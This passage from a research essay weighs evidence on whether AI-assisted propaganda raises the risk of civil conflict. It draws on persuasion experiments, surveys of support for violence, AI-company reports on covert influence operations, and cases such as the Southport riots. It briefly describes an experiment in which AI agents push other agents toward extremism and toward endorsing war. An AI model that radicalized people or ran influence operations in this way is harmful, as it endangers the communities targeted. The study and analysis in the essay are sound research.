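The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, the covert chatbot would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point difference could easily be due to chance.

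Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never saw a mention. But even among people who did receive the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

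The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A more forceful chatbot might have persuaded more people, but it would also have been easier to notice.

This experiment is closer to an information operation than the others because operations are usually covert, can't pay people to discuss politics for ten minutes, and target people who are busy with other things, as the chatbot's users were. But the participants were in some ways an unusually easy audience, since they had used the service for a month and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week. A new fake account starts without that trust or attention.

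An operation has more freedom than the chatbot in other respects. The chatbot had to wait for a suitable opening, but a fake account can raise a subject itself, post in a group where neighbours see one another's reactions, and choose a day when people are already talking about a killing. The chatbot was also a single voice, so the experiment could not test the effect of a fake crowd. Finally, the experiment concerned basic income, a subject that frightens few people, while an operation can spread warnings that armed men are approaching.

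An operation could therefore have an effect larger than one point, though 21 points is not a realistic forecast. The gap between the two figures is still a good reason to distrust predictions that multiply the effect of a conversation with a paid participant by a country's population.

### Counting people who support violence

Researchers often try to connect persuasion with violence by asking people whether they would support violence. The answers depend heavily on the question, as these American results show.

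| Question | Share endorsing violence | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Is it justified for your party to use violence for its political goals? | 18.5% (median of earlier estimates) | Westwood and colleagues |
| The same subject, with specific acts and attentive respondents | 2.9% (median) | Westwood and colleagues |
| Is violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political aims? | 26.2% | *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, for 2024 |
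| Do you support a partisan assault? | 3% | *Uncommon and nonpartisan* |
| Do you support a partisan murder? | 1.7% | *Uncommon and nonpartisan* |

The first two rows come from Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022), in *Current research overstates American support for political violence*. They ran four experiments with 4,904 people, starting two days after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. They argued that the usual survey question was too vague, because one person might think of a shove at a protest and another of murder. The question also offered five answers, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and researchers counted four of the five as support. If nobody supported violence but 31% of people picked an answer at random, researchers would count about 25% as supporting it (0.31 × 0.8).

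In one experiment, participants read about a driver who had hit supporters of the other party. To check attention, they were then asked to name the state where this happened. Of those who could, 12% called the driver's actions justified, compared with 38% of those who could not. When the crime was murder, fewer than 6% of attentive participants called it justified.

The political scientists Kalmoe and Mason, whose question Westwood and colleagues had criticised, objected in a published letter, *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*. They wrote that they had also asked about specific acts and had found support ranging from 1% to 80%, with the highest figure for the violence of the American Revolution. They also argued that aggressive people are more likely both to miss small details and to endorse violence sincerely, so using the attention test to exclude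 everyone who forgot the state could remove the people the survey was trying to find.

In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answered that an independent survey with a different attention test had found the same bias, and that they had calculated how much difference inattentive people could make rather than ignoring them. Support for violence was at most about 7% under generous assumptions about those people, but with no assumptions about them, support for murder could have been anywhere from 1% to 25%. Westwood and colleagues are probably right that most of the high figures come from vague questions and careless answers. But a survey of this kind can't accurately measure a very small violent minority, which is the group that matters most for the risk of civil conflict.

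The 26.2% figure has a similar weakness because it counts anyone who accepts violence for even one of 17 aims. If answers about different aims were unrelated, a rate of only 1.8% on each would produce it (1 − 0.982^17 ≈ 0.27). Real answers are related, so the true rates for some aims must be higher, but a few careless answers to each question could still add up to a large total.

Even by the lowest estimates of support for political violence, almost nobody who endorses it in a survey commits it. If 1.7% of American adults support a political murder, that is more than four million people, yet Westwood and colleagues cite a count of 48 incidents of political violence in the country in 2019. An experiment that raised or lowered this support would therefore provide only weak evidence about how much violence would follow.

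### Correcting beliefs about the other side

People also greatly overestimate their opponents' support for violence. In October 2020, the research organisation More in Common asked Americans about an imagined election that their own candidate claimed was stolen. Its *From Our Archives* reports that 96% of Democrats and 97% of Republicans rejected physical attacks on their opponents, but each side thought about half of the other would support such attacks.

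*Correcting inaccurate metaperceptions reduces Americans' support for partisan violence* (Mernyk, Pink and colleagues, 2022) proposed that people support violence partly because they exaggerate the other party's support for it. The study found that correcting the exaggeration reduced their own support. If the correction works, a false story that makes the other side look more violent could plausibly increase support for violence.

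Later studies were less encouraging. Druckman (2023), in *Correcting misperceptions of the other political party does not robustly reduce support*, found that corrections had no effect when people also received competing information, as they usually would outside an experiment. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* combined 67 statistical tests from 12 studies and found weak evidence for corrections. In its new experiments with 2,846 people, corrections had no consistent effect on support for violence. Those experiments tested the idea only indirectly, because they corrected beliefs about the other party's members, policies and respect for democracy, not beliefs about its support for violence.

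*Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* also provides some evidence from a place with a violent conflict, based on research among Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel. Large majorities of both groups opposed violence, but each greatly underestimated the other's opposition. Learning the other group's actual views made participants more opposed to violence themselves. The research still measured only what people said, but the participants had more reason than most Americans to fear an attack.

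### AI experiments on hostility and fighting

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether AI-made propaganda makes people more willing to fight. An obvious reason is that researchers can't ethically try to turn volunteers into militants, particularly in a country where a militia is recruiting.

The closest experiment, *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), used AI agents instead of people. Some agents tried to persuade others to hold more extreme beliefs. The targets became more hostile to opponents and expressed more willingness to go to war, and after about ten exchanges they also supported violent protest slightly more than agents in a comparison group. These results show how language models respond to one another, but they are poor evidence about people, because an agent that says it would go to war has no life to risk or family to leave.

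One experiment with people did measure support for political violence. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,042 Americans six to eight days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them suspected some kind of conspiracy. Talking to an AI that argued against their theory lowered their belief in it by about 7 points out of 100, compared with talking to one about something unrelated. Support for political violence did not change, but it was already very low, with an average score of about 12 in both groups, so it had little room to fall. The result doesn't show whether an AI that spread conspiracy theories would raise support for violence.

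Most other AI experiments on relations between groups also tried to reduce hostility. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats spent ten minutes talking to a chatbot that played a Republican, while others discussed cats and dogs or played a video game. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that took on a party identity and a position on an issue. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) found that a chatbot reduced Americans' polarisation over the war in Ukraine by 20 percentage points and that the effect lasted a month. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment with 527 Americans, had more mixed results, and the effect on attitudes between groups depended on how the researchers set up the conversation.

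These reductions in hostility don't show that AI could increase hostility by the same amount, because one may be easier than the other. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports some evidence of such a difference. Conversations with an AI that argued against people's views made them less confident in those views for up to 21 days, but conversations with one that tried to reinforce their views did not make them more confident. If the same is true of hatred, a chatbot would be better at raising doubts than at turning a sympathiser into a fanatic. But these conversations were about subjects such as housing and economic policy, where few people want revenge for harm done to friends or relatives.

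Some experiments have tested hostile propaganda in places with serious ethnic or religious divisions, though without AI. In *Misinformation, Narratives, and Intergroup Attitudes* (2025), Daxecker, Fjelde and Prasad showed people in West Bengal, India, a false message after the 2021 elections to study its effect on hostility between groups. *Transnational Propaganda and Ethnic Polarization* (2025) used a similar design to study Chinese propaganda in Malaysia. Researchers could repeat such studies to compare AI-written messages with human-written ones, but the studies would still measure only attitudes.

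### Small averages and a few violent people

Even if eight weeks of covert persuasion hardly change opinions about a policy on average, AI propaganda might still be able to start a war, because an average can hide large changes in a few people. An average shift of 1 point could mean that everyone moved by 1 point, or that one person in 100 moved by 100 points and nobody else moved.

A small shift in everyone's attitudes changes the number of people at the extremes proportionally more than the number on either side of the middle. Suppose that willingness to join an armed group is normally distributed among 10 million adults, and that only those more than four standard deviations above the average, about 317 people, would join. If propaganda raised everyone's willingness by 0.034 standard deviations, the effect of the covert chatbot, the number would rise by 15%, to about 365. The same shift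 would move an evenly divided vote by little more than 1 percentage point. If willingness rose by 0.36 standard deviations, the effect of the open conversation, about 1,360 people would join. Fearon and Laitin thought that 500 to 2,000 guerrillas were enough to sustain a long war.

The calculation assumes that willingness to fight shifts as easily as an opinion about basic income, and that people at the extreme shift as much as everyone else. Nobody has tested either assumption, and people at the extreme might shift less. Velez and colleagues found some sign that the open conversation had less effect on people with stronger views, although this depended on how they analysed the data. Someone close to joining an armed group may also have personal reasons built up over years, which a chatbot's remark would hardly alter.

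An experiment of ordinary size would not show whether a campaign makes a very small share of people willing to kill. About 1,150 people in the covert group completed the final survey. If a campaign made one person in 10,000 willing to kill, a group of that size would most likely include no such person. In a country with 10 million adults, the same campaign would produce 1,000 of them. The existing experiments neither rule out such an effect nor provide evidence for it.

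The petition experiments support this reply better than the bell curve does. Most of the additional signatures came from people who already agreed with the cause, so an AI may be able to make sympathisers act without making them more extreme. Two of the better techniques, having people plan how they would act and leading them from small commitments to larger ones, each raised signing by about 21 percentage points. A recruiter could use both, but a petition takes a minute to sign, and nobody has shown that the same techniques work when the next step is to take up arms.

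There is also no general shortage of sympathisers. In the 2024 survey, 3.6% of Americans strongly agreed that a civil war was needed "to set things right". That would be more than nine million adults. Many may have answered carelessly, but even a hundredth of that number would be far more than a rebellion needs. They have not started one, which fits Fearon and Laitin's view that rebels usually lack opportunity rather than motive. An operation would therefore probably do more harm by helping existing sympathisers find each other, choose a target and trust that others would turn up than by persuading new ones. None of the persuasion experiments tests whether an operation could help sympathisers in these ways.

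### Beliefs about what others will do

The other reply to the sceptic is that opinions may be the wrong thing to measure. According to the theories about coordination and fear, an operation may be able to raise the risk of conflict just by changing what people expect others to do.

The conspiracy experiments show that AI can change beliefs within days of an event, even when little is known about it. In a similar experiment after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, Costello and colleagues found that AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by about as much as before. *Generative AI and disinformation* (2025) tested political advertisements with AI-made presenters. Presenters of the viewer's own ethnic group raised the viewer's support for a cause and their estimate of how many other people supported it, even when a label disclosed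 the use of AI. *Why partisans feel hated* cites Eugen Dimant's finding that expecting the other side not to cooperate leads to conflict between groups.

The American surveys also show the weakness of this reply. Each party already thought that half of the other would support attacks on it, yet hardly anyone attacked first. In the earlier example of two villages, a 21% chance of attack was enough to make attacking first the better choice. Supporting an attack is a much smaller step than carrying one out, which may explain part of the difference. Americans can also expect the police to protect them from their neighbours and to arrest them if they attack first. In a district without police, the same false belief would leave people with fewer safe choices.

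Competing information probably matters as well. Druckman found that it could cancel the effect of a true correction, and it might also cancel the effect of a false rumour. For example, a resident who hears that armed men are gathering in the next village could check by phoning a cousin there, unless the network is down or the families no longer speak.

Researchers could study people's expectations of attack without inciting anyone. In a tense district, they could ask people how likely they think an attack is, have a chatbot give some of them accurate information, and measure whether those people become less afraid and less inclined to arm themselves. This would show how easily AI can change the beliefs most important to theories that explain conflict by fear, although it would not test whether AI can make people more afraid.

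## AI-assisted operations seen in real conflicts and riots

Most of the AI-assisted operations that investigators have uncovered reached only a small audience. Unlike persuasion experiments, whose volunteers have agreed to pay attention, real operations have to find their own audience. Those that reached more people usually did so through a radio station, a news site or an account with many followers. It is much harder to tell whether any of these operations caused violence, partly because the fighting had often started first.

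### A benchmark from 2016

One of the most detailed measurements of a covert campaign's reach predates generative AI. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) counted the posts from Russia's fake accounts in the feeds of 1,496 American Twitter users during the 2016 presidential election. The same users answered surveys in April and again just before the vote, so the researchers could check whether people with more of these posts in their feeds changed their minds more than others did.

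An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one of the Russian campaign's posts in their feeds over eight months. But in the last month the average feed contained only about 4 of these posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. That average overstates the typical user's exposure, because 10% of users accounted for 98% of the exposure and the median user had none that month. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did, so the campaign mainly reached people who already supported Donald Trump, the candidate it favoured.

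Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure to the posts and changes in opinions, polarisation or votes. They estimated that the posts lowered support for Trump by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1.15 points lower to 0.78 points higher. They ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations for 17 of the 18 measures of opinions and perceived polarisation.

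That limit is fairly tight for a study of an election but loose for one of violence. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a sixth of the limit, so an effect of that size in 2016 could easily have gone undetected. The data are also observational, so something other than the posts could have hidden a real effect. And the surveys covered policy and voting, not whether anyone became more willing to hurt an opponent.

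### One propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly, a website that was part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet. Researchers know the day its operators started using AI, which is rare. The operators copied articles from other sites almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when they began publishing rewritten versions. One of the first still carried a note crediting OpenAI's GPT-3 language model.

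In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared 22,889 articles from before and after that date. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times that of the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of subjects. The researchers then showed each of 880 American adults an article about the war in Ukraine from either before or after the change. Articles from both periods made readers more likely to agree with the article's main claim, with no significant difference between the two, and readers found the site equally credible in both cases.

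AI therefore seems to have let the operators publish more without making the articles less convincing, although other things may have changed at the site in the same month. What the operators gained is less clear, because Wack and colleagues counted articles, not readers. They think the rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a working newsroom. The stories that spread most widely were ones the operators had invented, such as a false report that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten articles may have helped the yacht story look respectable, but people with their own audiences spread it.

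### What AI companies have found

AI companies publish reports on some of the accounts they ban. Their investigators have unusually good evidence of AI's involvement because they can read what a propagandist asked a model to write and then search for the same text online. They rate operations from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. A category 1 operation stays on one platform and never reaches real communities, while a category 4 operation has reached mainstream media.

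The examples below come from four publications from 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The other three are OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*.

| Operation | Reach that investigators observed | Category | Source |
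|---|---|---|---|
| Comments and cartoons about American trade policy, probably from China | Little or no engagement for most posts | 1 | OpenAI, June |
| About 70 fake news sites, run by a French advertising company | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, most with little engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| About 1,000 fake accounts aimed at voters in Malaysia | No evidence of reaching real communities | 2 | Anthropic |
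| Fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party in Bangladesh | Videos on several channels, no evidence of a wider audience | 3 | Anthropic |
| Promotion of a supposed research institute, very likely from Russia | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000–20,000 followers for each of its Telegram channels | Low 3 | OpenAI, August |
| Articles on African politics, many under the name of an apparently invented academic, probably from Russia | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page and almost none for three others, but articles on African news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI, February |
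| Russian propaganda on a radio station in the Central African Republic | Daily FM broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |

Distribution seems to have mattered more than content. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven posts from a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each on a different account. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The texts weren't identical and the accounts may have differed in other ways, but the wording is unlikely to explain much of a gap that large. This supports the argument by Simon, Altay and Mercier that reaching people is harder than producing content.

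The radio operation reached listeners because it used an existing station. Radio Lengo Songo broadcasts from Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. Investigators at the project All Eyes on Wagner found that the Russian mercenary company Wagner had created and funded it in 2017. A Russian-speaking operator used Anthropic's model Claude to prepare material that supported Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. The station presented this material as the work of local journalists. AI reduced the number of staff the operator needed, but Wagner had funded the station for years before chatbots like Claude were available.

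The same operator also made the request that came closest to causing deaths of any in these reports. According to Anthropic, the operator wanted Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. If the plan had worked, soldiers would have done the harm, much as the state organised the killing in Rwanda. The country had already been in civil conflict for most of the time since 2012, so the plan would not have started one, but it might have driven some of the people named, or their relatives, to join the rebels.

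Recruitment is also more directly linked to armed conflict than ordinary propaganda is. In one operation that Anthropic stopped, the operators shared an AI agent, which they used to pose as real people and to seek recruits in Iran. The operation was aligned with the Mojahedin-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. A recruiter needs far fewer replies than a propagandist, so view counts would be a poor measure of such an operation's success.

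Engagement was low in most of these cases partly because of how companies find them. Anthropic notes that it sees operations while they are still producing content, and that it stopped several before they could build an audience. The companies also choose which cases to publish, and they have a commercial interest in showing that they catch misuse early.

Each AI company sees only its own users. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later status reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without its help. The reports described a much larger programme with at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on its own computers. OpenAI learned of this programme only because the user had ChatGPT edit the reports.

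None of the operations in the table was an AI swarm, and there is still no clear evidence of autonomous swarms working at scale. The Bangladeshi operation was the most automated in the table. One man's software produced headlines and false stories in fixed batches and queued videos for release up to a month ahead. But the software did not adapt to how viewers responded, which a swarm would have to do.

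### Mali, where the war came before the internet

Most of the people behind online propaganda in Mali are already fighting there or support a side that is. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* lists the state's forces, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist coalition JNIM, foreign governments and contractors. These groups argue over who has betrayed the country and whose soldiers are legitimate. Professional journalists can do little to check them, since about 68% of those in one survey worried about censorship or censored themselves, particularly on security.

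*Digital Communication as a Weapon* (De Bruijn, 2025) describes propaganda by the two main sides in Mali's conflict. The army's communication department promotes its victories on TikTok and X, where videos of women dancing in military dress have been popular. To attract recruits, JNIM's media company publishes pictures of fighters sharing meals and praying together on Muslim holidays. Neither kind of propaganda requires AI. Malians doubt the army's version more openly in private WhatsApp groups, so its popularity on public platforms may exaggerate how many people believe it.

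Users copy posts from X and Facebook into WhatsApp groups, and the claims then spread offline. Many of these groups serve a single ethnic community. One man in Bamako, Mali's capital, belonged to more than forty groups, most of them for his own community. WhatsApp also carries voice messages, so people who cannot read can follow the news and pass it on. A cloned voice would probably be more useful than AI-written text to a propagandist trying to reach them.

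Radio and word of mouth spread the claims further, but the people who pass a story on can also drop it or change it. About 35% of Malians used the internet at the start of 2024, and a year later nearly 20% of adults regularly used social media. At least four in five adults therefore hear an online rumour second-hand, if they hear it at all. They may find it more believable from someone they know, but a radio presenter or an imam may also decide that it is nonsense. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* warns that where internet access follows ethnic or regional lines, a campaign could mobilise one group while the others hardly notice it.

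Online propaganda can't have done much to start the war in Mali, because only 2.8% of Malians used the internet when the rebellion broke out in the north in 2012. Since then, the fighting and the phone network have both spread to the centre of the country, and armed groups have found the network useful. De Bruijn found that some Malians abroad, who follow events at home through WhatsApp, send money that militia members can use to buy weapons, which would make the war longer or deadlier. De Bruijn considers it difficult to establish a direct causal link between online messages and physical violence, and leaves the question to further research.

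The experience of the small town of Boni suggests that reducing communication may not reduce violence. Jihadists blockaded the town three times between 2021 and 2025. In 2023 they destroyed a phone mast there, and the government then cut off the internet completely to disrupt the jihadists' communications. They had their own channels and carried on. Residents could not call for help or tell anyone that they were starving, and de Bruijn thinks the isolation may have driven some of them to seek the jihadists' protection.

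### Ethiopia and Congo, and what came first

Ethiopia's civil war of 2020 to 2022 also produced a lot of online hatred, much of it organised. The government and its supporters used Twitter to portray the Tigray People's Liberation Front (TPLF), which ran the northern region of Tigray, as a threat to the country's existence. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* cites research showing that they also dismissed Western criticism as neo-colonial, and that Ethiopians abroad helped spread both messages. Some hashtags, which researchers call "hatetags", marked whole groups as enemies.

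But the political dispute was already serious before the war made these hashtags prominent. The TPLF had dominated the national government for nearly three decades until it lost power in 2018. When the government postponed national elections in 2020, Tigray held its own election in September, and each side declared the other illegitimate. The war began in November, when Tigrayan forces attacked federal army bases. The TPLF had recently lost power but still had trained soldiers and controlled a region, which puts it close to the most dangerous case in the research by Cederman, Wimmer and Min.

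Current generative AI had no part in starting this war, because the two sides signed a truce on 2 November 2022, four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The war would very probably still have begun without the Twitter campaign, though the campaign might have prolonged it by keeping up support at home and deflecting pressure from abroad.

Researchers found hostile language about ethnic and religious groups in Facebook discussions of the conflict in Ethiopia's Amhara region between September and December 2023. By then the army and local militias had been fighting for months, so the posts could as easily be a result of the war as a cause. The clearest use of AI so far is in a separate dispute over Ethiopia's claim to a port on the Red Sea. Former officials have helped to spread AI-made images, videos, voices and songs that promote the claim. Ethiopia lost its coast when Eritrea became independent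 in 1993, so if this propaganda helped to start a war, it would most likely be one between states.

A more recent operation, by the French advertising company in the table, concerned the war in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. The company certainly used Claude to write or rewrite its articles. Anthropic counted 318 about Congo, which typically took the Congolese government's side against neighbouring Rwanda. On 11 September 2025, the fake news sites published almost identical articles on the conflict within three minutes of one another. A paying customer may have had an interest in the war, but Anthropic could not identify one and found no evidence that a government had directed the work.

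Here too, the violence began before the operation. The M23, a rebel group that United Nations experts say Rwanda supports, had resumed its war against the Congolese government in late 2021 and captured the city of Goma in January 2025. The company registered its websites in mid-2025. Its Congolese news page was the most popular in the network, but the network had hardly any real audience when Anthropic shut down the account. The war would almost certainly have taken the same course without the articles.

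### The riots after the Southport murders

In England in 2024, by contrast, the false story came before the riots. Shortly before noon on 29 July, 17-year-old Axel Rudakubana attacked a children's dance class in Southport, near Liverpool, and killed three girls. About two hours later, a post on X described the suspect as a "Muslim immigrant". About five hours after the attack, another post gave him the invented name "Ali-Al-Shakati" and called him an asylum seeker on an intelligence watch list. The first post received more than 3.8 million views, and the second received about 27 million within a day, according to the Oman Observer's report on a parliamentary committee's findings.

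Accounts with large followings spread the story. According to Hyphen's *Overseas X accounts that fuelled 2024 riots still targeting UK Muslims* (2025), one called End Wokeness repeated the name that evening and cited Channel3 Now, an account that imitated a news outlet. The police could not legally name the suspect because of his age, but they did say he was born in Cardiff (Full Fact, 2024). Around midday on 30 July, the police said the name was wrong. That evening, after a vigil for the victims, a riot broke out in Southport. Over the following week, rioters in other towns attacked mosques and migrants.

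AI played some part in the riots. *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by the British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, says that people used generative AI to spread misleading content and to make platforms promote certain posts. But the riots would probably have been much the same without AI. Anyone could have made up the false name without it, and the name reached millions because popular accounts repeated it and platforms recommended it. The report's summary presents AI mainly as something that could make the next crisis more dangerous.

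It is harder to tell whether the riots would have happened without the false story. Rioters targeted mosques, which is easier to explain if many of them believed the killer was a Muslim, and the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, called the online environment a significant factor in inciting the violence. But the police had said hours before the first riot that the name in the story was wrong. On 1 August a judge allowed the press to publish the suspect's real name, and some of the worst rioting came that weekend. People who rioted then may not have heard or believed the correction, though some of them would probably have rioted without the false story, because the murders were real and they were already hostile to Muslims and migrants.

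The view counts don't show whether the posts contributed to the violence, because they include people in other countries and repeat views, and nearly everyone who saw the posts stayed at home. A study like Müller and Schwarz's of German towns might separate the effect of the posts from the effect of the murders. Another parliamentary committee, on home affairs, argued that the lack of official information had made it easier for falsehoods to spread. That suggests also comparing this case with killings after which the police were free to give details on the first day.

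The violence was low-level, however much the false story contributed to it. The rioters formed no armed organisation, and the police and courts ended the disorder within about ten days. Neither these riots nor the hate crimes in Germany and Russia can show how far such violence would go in a country with a weak state and rival militias.

### Doubt about real atrocities

AI can also do harm by making true reports easier to reject, because people know that AI-generated fakes exist. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them children. When Iran's foreign minister published a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called it AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed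 the photograph was authentic.

People under attack had similar doubts during the shorter war of June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran. Alimardani and Rigot write that parts of the population assumed the government was inventing civilian deaths, because it had lied to them for decades. Many also distrusted Israel's warnings to leave certain areas, some of which came at night or with inaccurate descriptions. AI-made emergency alerts and fake official messages were also circulating, and an internet blackout made it hard to check anything. Someone who ignored a real warning because it might be fake could have died.

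Social media users have also mistaken real people for AI fakes. Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family, had to spend hours proving that he existed after Bluesky users took the garbled English embroidered on his blanket for an image generator's mistake. Such misspellings are common on cheap textiles.

These examples show that the accusation is easy to make, but not how many people believed it. Iranians distrusted their government long before generative AI, and the government had often dismissed evidence of its violence as a foreign fabrication. The government also used AI for propaganda in the 2026 war. Anthropic found that one network with links to the Iranian state had attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including the RAND Corporation. Both wars were between states, so they are only indirect evidence about civil conflict.

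When convincing fakes are easy to make, real videos become weaker evidence. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10% chance that soldiers massacred civilians in a town. A video would appear 80% of the time if they did, and a convincing fake would appear 2% of the time if they didn't. After seeing a video, the viewer should put the chance of a massacre at about 82%. If fakes became common enough that one would appear 40% of the time without a massacre, the same video should raise the estimate only to about 18%.

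Distrust of footage could raise or lower the risk of civil conflict. Armed men have less reason to hold back if nobody trusts the footage, but people who doubt videos are also harder to enrage with a fake one. The net effect would depend on whether people doubt all footage equally. The Minab case suggests that they don't, because the accounts that rejected the photograph belonged to opponents of the government that had published it. If each community believes every video of its own dead and dismisses every video of the other's, fakes will still provoke people, while genuine evidence will be much less effective at shaming the killers.

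### Cases chosen because violence occurred

All these cases share a weakness as evidence, because they drew attention only after violence occurred. Parliament investigated the rumours about Southport because riots followed. False names for suspects probably circulate after many notorious crimes, but when no violence follows, nobody investigates the rumours and the record of them is soon lost.

Investigating only the murders that riots followed can't show whether false rumours raise the risk of a riot, because rumours may be just as common after other murders. Suppose a group of countries has 1,000 shocking murders, riots follow 20 of them, and investigators find a false rumour behind 18 of the 20. Nobody investigates the other 980 murders. If false rumours also spread after 882 of those, the risk of a riot was 2% with a rumour (18 of 900) and 2% without one (2 of 100), so rumours made no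 difference. If they spread after only 490, the risk was nearly nine times as high with a rumour (about 3.5%) as without one (0.4%).

Hindsight makes the problem worse, because someone who knows that a coup happened may too readily attribute it to an earlier plan to stir up unrest. The user linked to Rybar also asked ChatGPT for help planning covert campaigns in Africa, with an estimated cost of up to $600,000 a year for the most ambitious. One set of ideas, for Madagascar, included inflaming protests. In October 2025 the army took power there after weeks of protests, which had begun over cuts in water and electricity. OpenAI could not find any activity on the ground in Africa that matched the proposals, and propagandists who sell their services have every reason to promise more than they can deliver.

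Researchers could avoid part of this problem by using the company reports, which start from operations rather than from violence. They could take every operation the companies have exposed, including those in places that stayed calm, record what happened there over the next two years, and compare the results with similar places where no operation is known. Some of the comparison places would have had undetected operations, which would make the difference between the two groups look smaller than it was. Propagandists also prefer troubled places, which would make the difference look larger.

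## How large an effect would be, and whether it could be detected

UCDP's records are less prone to this kind of selection, because they are meant to include every conflict that meets the definition, whether or not anyone blamed it on a rumour. But only a handful of conflicts start each year, so even a considerable increase in risk from AI might not be detectable in the annual totals for decades.

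### The record number of conflicts

The number of conflicts involving at least one state has risen since ChatGPT's release. Uppsala University counted 56 in 2022, 59 in 2023, 61 in 2024 and 65 in 2025. But conflicts between states account for the whole increase since 2023. There were two in 2023, four in 2024 and eight in 2025, which leaves 57 conflicts inside states in each of those years.

Those are the totals as first published, and UCDP revises them when new information arrives. Rustad describes 65 as six more than in any earlier year, which implies that the 2024 figure is now 59 or lower. If four of those were between states, there were at most 55 internal conflicts in 2024, and the number rose slightly in 2025.

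The number of conflicts was also high before generative AI. In *Organized violence, 1989–2018 and peace agreements*, Pettersson, Högbladh and Öberg counted more than 50 conflicts in every year from 2015 to 2018, a level previously reached only in 1991. They attributed this largely to the spread of Islamic State, which was fighting in 16 conflicts in 2017. In NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows*, Pettersson said UCDP's data could not establish a direct causal link between changes in American policy and the increase in 2025. The data are no better suited to identifying an effect of AI.

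The total can also rise because conflicts last longer. If five start each year and last ten years on average, about 50 are under way at any time. If they last 12 years, about 60 are. Governments and rebels seem to be settling fewer of their conflicts. Pettersson and colleagues counted 82 peace agreements between 1991 and 1994, or 43 for every 100 years of active conflict, but only 23 between 2015 and 2018, or 11 for every 100.

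### How many conflicts start each year

By the end of 2018, UCDP had recorded 286 different conflicts since the Second World War, or about four new ones a year. This count includes wars between states, so the figure for civil conflict alone is somewhat lower. But the count leaves out old conflicts that start again. Gates, Nygård and Trappeniers (2016), in *Conflict Recurrence*, reported that 159 of the 259 conflicts then on record had recurred. If each of those restarted once, the world has had about six onsets a year.

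Analysts differ on which of these figures to use. Our World in Data's *Number of new conflicts* (2026), for instance, leaves out restarts. Civil wars are rarer than civil conflicts under any counting rule. Fearon and Laitin counted 127 civil wars in 55 years, or 2.3 a year.

UCDP's onset data for 1946 to 2018 contain 10,142 country-years, according to *UCDP Onset Data (v. 19.1)*, a documentation page for the statistical software package peacesciencer. Dividing 286 new conflicts by that number gives a base rate of about 2.8 per 100 country-years.

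### How long detection would take

Suppose an average of λ conflicts start each year, and AI then raises this rate by a proportion r (r = 0.1 is a 10% rise). A researcher counts the onsets in the T years before the change and the T years after it. The expected difference is λrT. If onsets are independent and the underlying rate is constant within each period, each count follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. The variance of the difference is therefore λT + λ(1 + r)T, or λT(2 + r).

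Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% power). To meet both standards, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations, made up of 1.96 for the first and 0.84 for the second:

λrT = 2.8 × √(λT(2 + r))

Squaring both sides and solving for T gives:

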